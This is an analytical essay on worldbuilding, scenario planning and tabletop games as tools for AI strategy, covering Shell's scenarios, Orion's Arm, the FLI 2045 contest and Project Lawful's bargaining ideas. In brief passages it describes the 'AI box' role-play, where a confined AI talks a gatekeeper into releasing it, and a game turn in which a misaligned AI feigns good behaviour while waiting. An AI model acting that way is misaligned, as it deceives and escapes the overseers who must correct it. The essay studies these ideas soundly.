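# Shared fictional worlds, scenarios and role-play as tools for thinking about AI strategy

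## Shared settings, scenarios and role-play: what they are and how they can inform or mislead

Shared settings, scenarios and role-played games are three ways of thinking about the future by inventing part of it. People who work on advanced AI use all three, largely because the events that worry them have no close precedent to study. Nobody has lived through a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). Nor has anyone seen a government deal with a superintelligence that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Race dynamics, the pressure on rival companies or states to move faster and take more risk because the others might get there first, have historical parallels, but none is close. So researchers and officials write these events out as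 stories or act them out around a table. This can sharpen their judgement, but it can also leave them believing something that an author or designer put in only to keep the story moving.

### The three forms

A shared setting is a fictional world that many authors write in under common rules about what is true there. *Medea: Harlan's World* (1985), an anthology that the science fiction writer Harlan Ellison organised, is an example. Hal Clement worked out the astrophysics and geology of an invented moon. Poul Anderson, Larry Niven and Frederik Pohl added its weather, its animals and the politics of its inhabitants. Those four and seven other writers then set stories there.

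A scenario is a connected, step-by-step account of how events could unfold, without a claim that the whole sequence will happen. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell wrote one in 1972 in which the oil-producing countries hold back output, prices climb steeply by the end of 1975, and governments in the importing countries step in. The best-known AI example is *AI 2027*, a story from 2025. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, surveyed how planners use the word and found broad agreement that a scenario is a plausible narrative about the future and one of a set of alternatives.

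A forecast, unlike a scenario, is a statement that can later be marked right or wrong, usually with a date and a probability. "Oil will cost more than $10 a barrel on 1 January 1975, 70% likely" is a forecast. The Shell scenario put the disruption in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. A forecast of the date would have been wrong, but most of the scenario's reasoning still holds.

Role-played games vary in scale. In a wargame, players' decisions shape a simulated conflict. A tabletop exercise is a light form of wargame, in which players spend a few hours discussing how to respond to unfolding events as decision-makers. One person might play the US president, another the head of an AI company, and a third the AI itself. A facilitator, called an umpire or referee in older games, runs the game and decides the results of the players' actions.

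### Where they come from

Armies used such games first. In 1824 a Prussian lieutenant, Georg Heinrich von Reisswitz, demonstrated his *Kriegsspiel*, or wargame, to a group of generals, and within weeks the chief of the general staff had obtained a royal order to buy a set for every regiment. *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (Conflict Simulation Group, University of Würzburg, 2019) describes how teams sat in separate rooms and wrote orders to imaginary subordinates, while umpires in another room held the only true map and wrote back what an officer in the field would have reported. According to *Kriegsspiel dice* (Heinemann, 2024), the game used dice from the start to represent the uncertainty of battle.

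Herman Kahn and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, brought the written scenario into planning in the 1950s. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, compares Kahn's scenarios to a film's plot synopsis. They were hypothetical sequences of events, and they persuaded the Air Force that different paths to nuclear war could end very differently. Shell's planners borrowed the approach around 1970. Meanwhile, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff were running political games in which players took the parts of heads of state and ministers. In Asterisk's *Shall We Play a Game*, the historian Jon Peterson traces the earliest use he could find of the term "role-playing game" to those games, from 1964. Collaborative science fiction developed separately, among novelists; the Medea project began with a seminar that Ellison held in Los Angeles in 1975.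 In an early AI case, the "AI box" role-plays of 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it.

### What a story adds to a list of probabilities

Shell's planners first tried scenarios for the French market. They combined two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, into four futures. The result was close to a list, and managers could do nothing with it. Wack, who ran the planning unit, is scathing in *Scenarios* (1985) about this kind of work, which puts numbers on what everyone already knows to be uncertain.

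The planners then asked what each oil-producing country would want. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within a decade, so it had a reason to seek higher prices instead of higher output. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had a reason to leave oil in the ground. No country had both ample reserves and ample use for the money. Once the planners had written down these motives, they saw a sharp rise in price as a consequence of what the producers wanted rather than one possibility among several.

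The same exercise discredited the plan Shell was following, which was to keep drilling, refining and expanding. The planners wrote out what the world would have to look like for that plan to work and called the result the "three-miracles" scenario. The first miracle was geological. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves the plan needed from it, but the plan needed all of them at once. (Wack gives no joint figure. With five provinces and independent odds for each, it would be about one in four hundred.) The second miracle was that producing countries would willingly drain their reserves to suit their customers. The third was that no war, accident or surge in demand would occur during years when the world had no spare capacity. Nobody at Shell had believed in all three miracles, but they had believed in the plan without ever having to list what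 it required.

Games can do the same. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month British wargame of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), only 22 ships were running by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days. This result was useful because anyone could check the supply of ships afterwards without trusting the game.

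A story can also raise a question that nobody had thought to ask. Kees van der Heijden thought this was the main benefit of scenarios. In a passage about Shell's experience, quoted in WikiEducator's *A brief history*, he contrasted forecasting, which gave answers, with scenarios, which made people ask "the crucial questions".

Most of these success stories come from advocates of the methods. Wack was describing his own department, and the ministry wrote its handbook to revive wargaming in the British forces. Peterson, who has less at stake, cannot think of any evidence that would show that *Kriegsspiel* helped Prussia win its wars, and points out that Kaiser Wilhelm II also gamed the quick offensive of 1914, which ended in trench warfare. Even at Shell, by Wack's own count, no more than a third of the critical decision centres really acted on the 1972 scenarios. Spelling out the steps does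 expose what a plan needs, but it is much harder to show that people then make better decisions.

### What each added step costs

Suppose a scenario about AI has ten steps, and each is 85% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. Every step looks like a safe bet. The chance of the whole sequence is the product of the ten:

P(all ten) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step 10, given steps 1 to 9) = 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

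So the story will probably not happen as told. The chance that all of it happens is 44% with five such steps and 4% with twenty. Yet names, dates and motives tend to make a story feel more believable even as they make it less likely, an effect psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

The phrase "given the earlier ones" is important, and people who know the arithmetic still get it wrong. During the 2016 US election campaign, the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, which multiplies out to less than 2%. When Trump had cleared four, the same method gave him a 25% chance of clearing the remaining two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is evidently stronger than Silver had thought, and Silver should have assumed that strength when estimating the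 later probabilities. Yudkowsky made this criticism in a post quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016). A separate entry on the *Multiple Stage Fallacy* adds that sceptics may be tempted to make a claim look improbable by dividing it into more stages.

The 20% is also only the probability of this particular sequence of steps. If the ten steps end with a company losing control of its AI, other sequences may end the same way, and their probabilities add to the total for that outcome. A reader who finds step six absurd has a good reason to reject the story, but that isn't by itself a reason to reject its ending.

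### Why a story is not data

Yudkowsky's best-known objection to thinking with stories is that the author picks the outcome. The machines in *The Terminator* start a nuclear war because a screenwriter decided that they would, so the war is not evidence of what machines do. According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* (Nesov, Ravid and steven0461), Yudkowsky first named the mistake of treating fiction as evidence in a 2003 talk. He sets out the full argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007).

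Yudkowsky argues that people treat films as history from somewhere else, even if they don't take them for prophecy. They reason as if the events had happened on another planet and the question were whether Earth would repeat them. He caught himself doing this when someone argued that the novelist Vernor Vinge saw little promise in brain-computer interfaces, because the most advanced character in one of Vinge's novels did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then noticed that he was defending a fictional character as if he were real.

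Some of the distortion comes from narrative convenience, which means making choices because they serve the story or the game (pace, drama, a small cast, surviving humans) rather than because they are likely. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct and nothing replaces it. That ending might be more likely than a heroic victory over robots, but it would make a poor film. Yudkowsky thinks correcting for such biases would still not be enough, because a story cannot express uncertainty. Even if a character doesn't know what is behind a door, the author has to choose one answer.

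He also argues that a story misleads people before they evaluate it. Most of the work in answering a hard question is finding the few possibilities, out of an enormous number, that deserve attention. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that work and is considering a possibility that a film studio chose.

This seems right about evidence, though Yudkowsky leaves room for one exception. Vinge did choose to write the character that way, and that choice may be slight evidence of what he expected. A careful forecaster's scenario is evidence of the same kind. It deserves as much weight as its author's judgement, however vivid it is.

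The best reply is that a story can test whether ideas are consistent with each other, even where it can't test whether they are true. Wei Dai (2010), in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*, concedes that fiction supplies little evidence but argues that it can supply insight, mainly by suggesting hypotheses that readers should have considered but hadn't. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would not need this, because it would already have worked out everything that follows from what it knows. People haven't, and writing out a world in detail is one way to discover that two comfortable beliefs can't both be true, as happened with the three-miracles scenario.

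Failing this kind of test is more informative than passing it, because a contradiction between the parts rules a world out, but many different worlds are consistent. The test also depends on the judgment of the person applying it. A commenter on *Learning from counterfactuals* (2020) describes how a novelist who wrongly believes that X leads to Y writes a book in which it does, and readers moved by Y come away in favour of X. *A Defense Of Taking Some Novels As Arguments* (2014) offers a partial remedy, which is to ask what would have to be true of the real world for the plot to be believable. This reveals the hidden assumption, but someone still has to check it.

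*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios for policymakers that the Centre for Future Generations completed in 2025, shows both deliberate consistency testing and selection on other grounds. The Centre chose nine yes-or-no questions about the future of AI, such as whether AI agents speed up AI research at least threefold. It then struck out those of the 512 possible combinations of answers that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It dropped worlds with an AI arms race but no automated AI research, which is a judgement about politics more than a contradiction. It also left out worlds in which anyone can download a powerful model and no large-scale misuse follows. The Centre says it did this because misuse mattered more to policymakers and the set had to stay small, not because such worlds are unlikely. But someone who reads only the finished scenarios will find none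 in which a powerful downloadable model does no great harm, and could easily mistake that omission for a finding.

### Premises, moves and rulings

One way to guard against this is to ask who decided each event. The UK Ministry of Defence lists a wargame's setting, its players' decisions and its adjudication as separate elements, and the same division works for stories. A premise is what a writer or designer fixes before the story or game begins. A move is a choice that a player makes, or that a writer makes for a character. A ruling determines the result of a move, and comes from the facilitator, the rules or the dice. Yudkowsky's objection applies most strongly to novels because one person supplies all three, whereas in a game at least the moves are outside the designer's control.

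In one invented turn, the premises are that it is January 2029, an American company has an AI that triples the speed of its research, and a Chinese rival is six months behind. The AI is also misaligned, which only the facilitator and the person playing the AI know. The players then choose their moves for the next three months. The company's chief executive sees an odd result in a safety test and pauses training for two months. China's leader orders spies to steal the model, the US president proposes talks, and the AI behaves impeccably and waits. The facilitator gives the theft a 40% chance of success, rolls a 3 on a ten-sided die, and announces that it succeeded. The facilitator doesn't roll for the pause, but simply declares that the engineers found nothing, because finding the fault in the first hour would end the exercise early.

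Over coffee, one of the players remarks that pausing is clearly a mistake, because the other side catches up and the search finds nothing anyway. But the players didn't produce those results. The six-month gap was a premise, the theft succeeded on odds that the facilitator made up, and the search found nothing because that was convenient for the story. The players contributed only their choices. The person playing the chief executive paused despite what the company stood to lose, and the person playing the Chinese leader preferred theft to talks. Those choices are some evidence about how real leaders might act, and better evidence if the players have held similar jobs. The game is very weak evidence about a superintelligence, since a human was playing it. Clara Collier, an *Asterisk* interviewer who had taken part in a similar AI game, asked Peterson how a design should handle players who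 are meant to be smarter than any human. Peterson could not recall reviewing a game that tried to.

Suppose instead that the chief executive had asked the president which agency a company should call about a result like that, and nobody at the table knew. That discovery alone would justify the afternoon, and anyone could check it the next morning with a few phone calls.

The ministry's handbook warns that facilitators can become a "dominant player" and advises them to rule with a light touch. It also cautions that a wargame can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable, and recommends running several games with different players or starting conditions. Repetition can reveal patterns in the players' choices, such as nine out of ten chief executives deciding to pause, but it doesn't make the facilitator's rulings more reliable. If the facilitator gives the theft a 40% chance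 of success, it will succeed in about forty of a hundred runs simply because of that estimate.

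## Orion's Arm and the 2045 contest: worlds built on fixed premises

Orion's Arm is an online encyclopedia of an invented future. Hundreds of volunteers have written for it, and anyone can contribute. Its history runs to about ten thousand years from now, when people and their descendants live across thousands of light-years and godlike AIs run the great empires. M. Alan Kazlev and Donna Malcolm Hirsekorn started the project in June 2000. The graphic designer Bernd Helfert and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who later helped design an AI strategy game called *Intelligence Rising*, joined early and also count as founders. The project includes some short stories, but nearly all of it is reference articles, so its premises are unusually easy to see.

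### Where the premises came from

The project began as Kazlev's idea for a novel. He wanted to write a space opera, an adventure story on an interstellar scale, that respected real science, but he ran into a problem that most of the genre ignores. Vernor Vinge had argued that once minds greater than human ones appear, people can no longer predict or understand what follows. Vinge called this point the Singularity. A writer who takes it seriously may be left with no human characters. Orion's Arm's *The Early Years* says "we have no space opera" if everyone turns into something beyond human.

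Vinge had dealt with this in *A Fire Upon the Deep* by changing physics, so that a Singularity cannot happen in the plane of the galaxy. Kazlev changed the history instead, so that some minds rise to godhood while most of humanity carries on. He defended this by analogy with microbes, which did not die out when complex animals appeared but gained new places to live. He also found the two usual alternatives annoying, because everyone ascending together sounded to him like religion and films such as *The Terminator* demonised AI. Humanity therefore survives in Orion's Arm partly for the sake of the plot and partly because Kazlev thought it plausible, and it is hard to tell now which reason mattered more.

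Other premises were arbitrary or chosen to suit the story. The mailing list first discussed how ships would travel between stars, and only three people took an active part. They thought warp drive too clichéd and slower-than-light travel much too limiting, so they chose a network of wormholes, which Kazlev had liked in Dan Simmons's novel *Hyperion*. The date of AD 10,000 was arbitrary. In 2002, drawing partly on the ideas of a more pessimistic new member, Kazlev made the mostly friendly galaxy more dangerous. This made for "a more exciting setting", according to Orion's Arm, which is more open than most authors about which premises it picked for effect.

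### How an article gets in

Contributors to Orion's Arm follow shared rules, which they call its canon, based on the real universe's known history and physical laws. Nothing can travel faster than light, and alien civilisations are rare. Contributors also assume answers to several open questions. In their world, machines can have minds, people can copy their own minds into computers, and a sufficiently clever engineer can stabilise the exotic matter a wormhole needs. Under the political rules, there was never one worldwide Singularity, and ordinary humans can never deliberately overthrow an AI empire.

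Orion's Arm's *Post material* requires a newcomer to start by posting an outline on the forum for other members to criticise. The author then posts a draft, waits for objections (preferably for a week), revises it and reposts it until there is a consensus that the article is ready. Editors tidy it and upload it, usually in a monthly batch. Authors have to defend their ideas, and saying that an idea is "cool" or that they strongly believe in it doesn't count as a defence.

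A scientific claim needs at least one good reference, but a claim about society needs only a plausible chain of events leading to it from the setting's existing premises. The second test is much weaker. In the project's own example, a war in which rival factions fight with giant robots and laser swords is not allowed, but a sports league in which teams build giant robots with plasma cutters and metal swords is probably fine. A persistent contributor can usually keep an idea like the giant robots by finding a better reason for it.

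The canon supplies the premises, contributors make the moves, and members and editors give the rulings. These rulings catch physical errors. Members once deleted a whole branch of technology, machines that handle matter at even smaller scales than nanotechnology, because they decided it was implausible. There is no comparable check on the politics. According to Orion's Arm's *HOW TO CONTRIBUTE*, the project's philosophy is that many people can imagine a more diverse future than one person can. That is surely right about planets and cultures, but every contributor starts from the same canon, and most are already optimistic about technology, according to Orion's Arm's *Forum Culture*. For twenty-six years the project has published articles in which AIs look after people, but that doesn't make it more likely that real AIs would.

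### A ladder of minds

In Vinge's novel, a mind's possible intelligence depends on which zone of the galaxy it is in. Contributors to Orion's Arm turned the zones into levels of mind, as the project's *Acknowledgements* explain. There are six levels above the human one. Moving up a level takes new forms of thought as well as more hardware, and minds on a lower level can neither understand nor predict those above. According to *Singularity Levels*, a level 1 mind thinks thousands of times faster than a person and solves problems that no human could. A level 2 mind is as far above level 1 as level 1 is above people. The godlike AIs, which contributors call archailects, begin at level 4.

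The dates below come from Orion's Arm's *Archailects*, converted from the setting's calendar, which counts from the 1969 Moon landing.

| Level | Typical hardware | Emerges around (AD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cyborg body, sometimes human-sized | 2270–2500 |
| 2 | A more advanced cyborg body | 3590 |
| 3 | A moon-sized computer, or several asteroid-sized ones | 4150 |
| 4 | Several computers the size of moons or of Jupiter | 4550 |
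| 5 | Several Jupiter-sized computers, plus some built around stars | 5900 |
| 6 | Thousands of Jupiter-sized and star-enclosing computers | 8000–10,000 |

The takeoff in Orion's Arm is very slow. The first superhuman minds are more than two centuries away, and reaching the second level takes another thousand years. This gives people time to spread out, adapt and have a history. The dates suit a writer who wanted a story spanning thousands of years, and readers shouldn't treat them as an estimate of how fast AI improves.

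For anyone who comes to Orion's Arm with questions about AI strategy, a more important gap is its nearly blank history of the next hundred years, when real companies and governments may have to deal with the first superhuman AIs. Within the setting, records of that period are fragmentary because political turmoil and information warfare destroyed so many of them. The real reason, which contributors give on the canon page, is that they don't want events that would date the project or start quarrels about present-day politics. That is sensible for an encyclopedia that has to last.

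### Many gods, and how large they can grow

By the end of 2000 the setting had several AI gods, or archailects, with separate empires, and it now has at least 10,000. Contributors therefore had to think about how superintelligences might differ. Sandberg wrote an article on AI politics in 2001, which another contributor rewrote in 2023 as *Political Science of Higher Toposophic Minds*. It sorts the higher minds by how well disposed they are to lesser beings and how much effort they devote to those beings.

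Patrons are benevolent and actively maintain near-utopias for the people in their care. Stewards are also benevolent but mostly leave people to run their own affairs. Ahumans treat people in their territory as an infestation. Solipsists, perhaps the most instructive type, hardly notice humans and will start a vast construction project without regard for who lives there. The article compares them to people in the industrial age, who ignored, exploited or destroyed plants and animals as convenient. This clearly illustrates how a superintelligence could be deadly without malice, though the 2023 rewrite makes it hard to know how much of the idea Sandberg had in 2001.

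Sandberg had also worked on the physics of "Jupiter brains", gigantic computers that could house one vast intellect or a whole society of software minds. He wrote about them in *The physics of information processing superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999), and in a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, he worked through two limits on their size.

One is delay, because a signal at the speed of light, c, takes up to 2R/c seconds to cross a sphere of radius R. In a human brain or a microprocessor, a signal crosses the whole in roughly the time one processing step takes. To keep that proportion, a computer with a radius of 6,000 km, a little smaller than the Earth, could manage only about 25 steps a second. One that takes a step every nanosecond could be only centimetres in size. Anything larger has to be a hierarchy of parts, each synchronised internally but only loosely connected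 to the rest.

The other limit is heat. A computer produces heat throughout its volume but, without pumped coolant, loses it only at its surface. If each cubic metre produces P watts, and the surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre at temperature T (σ is a physical constant), the two balance when

4πR² × σT⁴ = (4/3)πR³ × P, so R = 3σT⁴/P.

Molecular matter melts above about 3,600 K, so a sphere packed with processors that give off 100 watts per cubic centimetre can have a radius of at most 29 cm. If they gave off only as much heat per unit volume as a human brain, the limit would be 2 km. Running the processors more slowly and cooling them actively would raise it much further, but Sandberg concludes that asteroid-sized computers are far easier to build than Jupiter-sized ones.

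Signals between the parts of a mind spread across several stars would take years to arrive, so the mind would behave more like a population than a person. This gives some reason to expect many superintelligences instead of one, and it is a good example of what a setting with strict physics can bring out. But the contributors gave their larger archailects wormholes linking their parts, which let them grow almost without limit. They added the wormholes because three people on a mailing list found slower-than-light travel too restrictive for a story, so these interstellar gods can't be taken as a deduction from physics.

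### Why the gods keep people

Kazlev needed humans to survive in the setting, so the contributors have since had to explain why beings so far above humans would keep them alive. The article on archailects lists several possible motives without settling on one: artistic purposes, whim or affection, a supply of new archailects, something like gardening, or a reason that people couldn't grasp.

The canon rules also offer a reason why the archailects keep people around. Every higher mind needs a larger number of lesser ones beneath it, much as predators need a larger mass of prey. This reason is incomplete because no one says what the lesser minds provide, and the same rule puts the explanation beyond ordinary human understanding. Vinge's idea is used here in place of the missing explanation. But if people can't predict what a higher mind will want, they can't predict that it will want them alive,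 and his idea would account equally well for a galaxy with no people in it.

A better argument, made by some of the setting's inhabitants, is that human civilisations take up a negligible fraction of a Patron's resources. If so, even a faint fondness for people, or a mild respect for thinking beings, would be enough to save them. This has some force for a mind that commands whole stars, but much less while AIs and people share one planet and compete for the same land and energy. It also doesn't explain where the fondness comes from. Kazlev's comparison with microbes doesn't help much either, because microbes breed fast and live in places that animals have no use for. Humans facing a superintelligence may be more like large wild animals facing humans, which is roughly the comparison contributors draw for the Solipsists.

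The setting's history also contains a lot of luck. Early on, pro-human and anti-human AIs struggle for power in the solar system, and the anti-human ones end up leaving for other stars. Later, runaway technology destroys civilisation, but pockets of people survive. An AI called GAIA then takes over the Earth and expels nearly everyone on it. Each of these events could have ended humanity, and each time a writer had to choose a result that the species could survive.

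### Whether careful authors would agree

The science fiction writer Fernando Borretti has read the encyclopedia on and off since he was a teenager. In *The Best of Orion's Arm* he calls it "a huge influence on how I view the future", and he thinks its rigour justifies that influence. He describes hard science fiction as physics plus repeated deduction, so he expects two authors who know the same physical laws and think equally carefully to arrive at more or less the same world, because "reality overconstrains everything".

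This is often right for machinery. Anyone who calculates the waste heat of a very large computer will find that it has to run slowly or have elaborate cooling. But agreement has limits even for machinery, since Borretti left the wormholes and reactionless engines of Orion's Arm out of his own book because he considered them too speculative.

Orion's Arm itself shows that the claim fails for societies. Patrons and Ahumans live under the same physics, and the setting became more dangerous in 2002 without any change in the laws of nature. Vinge and Kazlev both saw that the Singularity would ruin a space opera, and they solved the problem in opposite ways.

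Physics can narrow the social possibilities. If a message takes ten years to reach a colony, no capital can govern it from day to day, whatever the colony's founders intended. But this rules out only one kind of empire. The colonists could still be free, enslaved or dead. To decide among these, an author has to know what the people and machines involved want, and physical laws don't determine that.

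Orion's Arm gives inconsistent guidance on how seriously to take its setting. Its guidance on forum culture says that the setting is fiction and need not reflect what members believe, but its welcome page describes "a transhumanist projection of what the future might look like" and calls the vision "plausible at every level". Someone who learned about superintelligence there as a teenager could understandably believe what they read, and experiments suggest that readers pick up false facts from fiction even without such claims of plausibility.

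### The 2045 contest

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, ran a contest covering some of the years that Orion's Arm leaves out. In January 2022 it offered $100,000 in prizes for plausible and hopeful worlds with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the organisers defined as AI at least as good as a human at every task. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams entered and 20 reached the final.

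Contest entries had to be set in 2045, in a world where AGI "has existed for at least 5 years" and the United States, the European Union and China are in a steady but uneasy balance. There have been "no major wars or other global catastrophes", and the world is "not dystopian". Entrants had to explain how the world got there. They wrote a timeline with two events and one statistic for each year from 2022, two short stories about a day in 2045, and answers to fourteen questions, including how their world had kept AGI safe and avoided an arms race. They also had to make a piece of art, music or video.

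In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre, one of the organisers, admitted to "a little bit of tension" between a technology as powerful as AGI and such a familiar world, which entrants had to resolve. Some commenters on the Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* doubted that anyone could. One expected superintelligence and a Singularity within a couple of years of AGI, and concluded that no plausible story could satisfy the rules. Another suggested getting round this by calling whatever AI exists seven years before the Singularity "AGI" and setting the story two years before the Singularity.

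An organiser replied that the forecasting site Metaculus gave roughly a 20% chance that the transition would take more than five years. The organisers wanted a future that was interesting but "not too interesting", and varied one thing at a time. A premise with a one-in-five chance is fine for a thought experiment, but the worlds also need peace, a stable balance of power and a good outcome, so the chance of all the premises holding together is well below one in five.

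*To Light*, by Mako Yass, won first prize. According to the Future of Life Institute (2023), its ideas include an inspection process by which AI developers agree to expose dangers before anyone unleashes them. In *Hall of Mirrors*, a third-place entry, inequality persists and AI splits society into separate media bubbles. According to the institute, people in this scenario develop AGI but keep it away from practical affairs, and narrower AI remakes the world instead.

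A team from two Cambridge research centres won a second prize with *Meraki*. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) describes a network of AIs called Cores that administers most of the world from a supercomputer under Antarctica. Regional Cores are largely autonomous because communication and processing power are limited, which is a smaller-scale version of Sandberg's point about delay. People deal with the Cores through friendly, embodied Avatars. A United Nations agency checks that the system takes account of many cultures' values, but the summary credits safety even more to a huge increase in funding for alignment (work on preventing misaligned AI) from the late 2020s.

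In this scenario, then, funding produces a safe AGI. Whether money can solve alignment is close to the central question, and the premises had already settled it. The oversight agency is even stranger, because an AI system created it and some of its inspectors are Avatars, which take instructions from the Cores. The team may address this in the full entry. Still, describing the institution in such detail makes the weakness visible, and lets readers raise specific objections that they couldn't raise against a vague call for international oversight.

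### What a guaranteed happy ending can teach

Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of the entries had included an international AI inspectorate. That figure would measure how often inspectorates appear in the good futures entrants imagined, or P(inspectorate | good outcome). A government deciding whether to set one up needs to know P(good outcome | inspectorate). To work that out, it also has to know how often inspectorates appear in futures that go badly. If they appear in 60% of those too, the inspectorate makes no difference. The contest excluded bad futures, so it can't provide this comparison.

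The contest can produce a list of requirements for a peaceful world. Asking how such a world avoided an arms race is close to what Shell's planners did when they listed the three miracles their expansion plan needed. But Shell's planners treated their list as a reason to doubt the plan, while the contest's entrants were competing to make their worlds look achievable.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, pointed out this danger in a comment on the contest's launch post. He asked readers to imagine commissioning optimistic stories about COVID in January 2020. Writers would make the virus less infectious, the masks more effective and the public more obedient. A government that planned from these stories might impose lockdowns harsh enough to do damage but too weak to stop the disease. In the same way, writers of optimistic AI stories would quietly set the difficulty of alignment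 and the speed of takeoff to "easy mode".

He proposed starting from a realistic world and letting entrants change only what people do in it, however difficult those actions might be. An organiser agreed that good outcomes were more interesting when they came from agency than from luck, and said the institute would consider adjusting the rules. Kokotajlo added that it was even more important to warn anyone who meant to learn from the results. That included the institute, which hoped the entries would inspire its policy work and reported that several of its existing initiatives had come out of a similar event in 2019.

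One finalist later admitted in the discussion that his entry had a version of this fault. In his world, governments adopted prediction markets and other new institutions almost without effort, which he thought unlikely in reality. He had also expected the other entries to be more optimistic. Many were gloomy about large corporations and the climate, but few seemed worried about alignment. This is only one contestant's impression, but it may be one of the contest's more useful results. The rules didn't require the safe outcome to be easy to reach, so if entrants made it easy anyway, that is some evidence of how people thought about AI in 2022.

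The Future of Life Institute's podcast noted that one entry featured digital nations, and that within months the Pacific state of Tuvalu "went virtual" in response to rising seas. The institute took this as a sign of how quickly outlandish ideas can become real. But 144 complete timelines would contain more than 6,000 dated events. With so many events, a few were bound to resemble something in the news, and a fair test would also count the misses.

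Later contests have mostly kept the hopeful premise. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, ran its own challenge for 2045. Its *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* describes the second-placed world, in which advanced AI and robotics are part of everyday life. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) was instead a contest about the risks, and it drew more than 180 entries. These can't serve as bad futures to compare with the hopeful worlds of 2022, because the contest asked for educational material about superintelligence and set no common premises or year-by-year timeline.

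## Project Lawful: fiction used to work out bargaining and AI design

Glowfic is role-play fiction that people write on an internet forum, as Thomas Kwa explains in *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences* (2022). Two or more authors share a story, and each writes for particular characters. They take turns posting passages, called tags, so no author can decide alone how a scene ends, whereas each team in the 2045 contest decided everything that happened in its own world.

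*Project Lawful*, also called *planecrash*, is a glowfic of more than a million words. Yudkowsky, under the pen name Iarwain, wrote most of it with an author known as lintamande. Its main character, Keltham, comes from an invented civilisation called dath ilan. He dies in a plane crash and wakes up in Cheliax, a poor medieval country whose rulers serve Hell. Nobody tells him about Hell, so he starts teaching logic, probability and economics to bring about an industrial revolution. Carissa Sevar, a military wizard written by lintamande, helps get as much knowledge from him as possible before he finds out.

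Yudkowsky and lintamande had their main premises before they began the story. According to a commenter on *ProjectLawful.com*, Cheliax is lintamande's version of a country in the tabletop role-playing game Pathfinder, and Yudkowsky had already written about dath ilan elsewhere. They filled in the rest as the plot required, and Yudkowsky sometimes asked people on Twitter for the best way to do something and used the answers for dath ilan. Pathfinder's rules limit what magic can do, and lintamande's characters can outwit Keltham. But the story has no independent facilitator, and neither author had the job of testing whether dath ilan would work.

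### Splitting twelve coins

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, from the economics textbook CORE Econ, gives the usual prediction for two purely self-interested players with $100. The proposer offers $1 and the responder takes it, because a dollar is better than nothing.

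Children in dath ilan learn a different answer, using twelve sweets called jellychips. Coins work just as well. If the fair split is 6 each and the proposer offers only 5, keeping 7, the responder should accept with a probability just under 6/7, or about 86%. On average the proposer then gets slightly less than

7 × 6/7 = 6 coins,

which is no better than making the fair offer. The same reasoning covers any low offer: the responder accepts with a probability just under 6 divided by what the proposer wants to keep.

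The entry *Ultimatum Game* turns "just under" into a formula by raising that fraction to the power 1.01. In its example the players divide $10, and the responder accepts an offer of $4 with probability (5/6)^1.01, or 83%. The same formula gives these results for twelve coins:

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 100% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
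| 5 | 7 | 85.6% | 5.99 | 4.28 |
| 4 | 8 | 74.8% | 5.98 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 10 | 59.7% | 5.97 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 11 | 54.2% | 5.96 | 0.54 |

A responder who always accepts will get low offers from anyone who knows it. Refusing everything below 6 protects against this, but two honest people whose ideas of fairness differ by one coin can then end up with nothing. Under the probabilistic rule, the same disagreement creates only about a one-in-seven chance of losing the deal.

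The rule costs the responder coins if the low offers keep coming. Across 100 offers of 5, the proposer would collect about 599 coins and the responder 428, and refusals would destroy the other 173. The responder accepts this risk to deter a sensible proposer from offering 5. That works only if the proposer knows the rule or can predict it. Against a stranger who knows nothing about it and will never play again, the responder loses 5 coins by refusing and gains nothing.

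Yudkowsky had published the idea years before he wrote it into the story, in a 2013 post called *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. He said it came from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety nonprofit he co-founded. In the post, the players can read each other's source code, so each can predict what the other will do. Full cooperation would earn them 12 points each, and no cooperation 8 each. If one thinks 12–12 is fair and the other insists on 11–13 in its own favour, they might settle on 10–11. The second player then does worse than it would have at 12–12, so it gains nothing by claiming a convenient idea of fairness. A later post, *Cooperative Oracles*, generalised this mathematically, giving every player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

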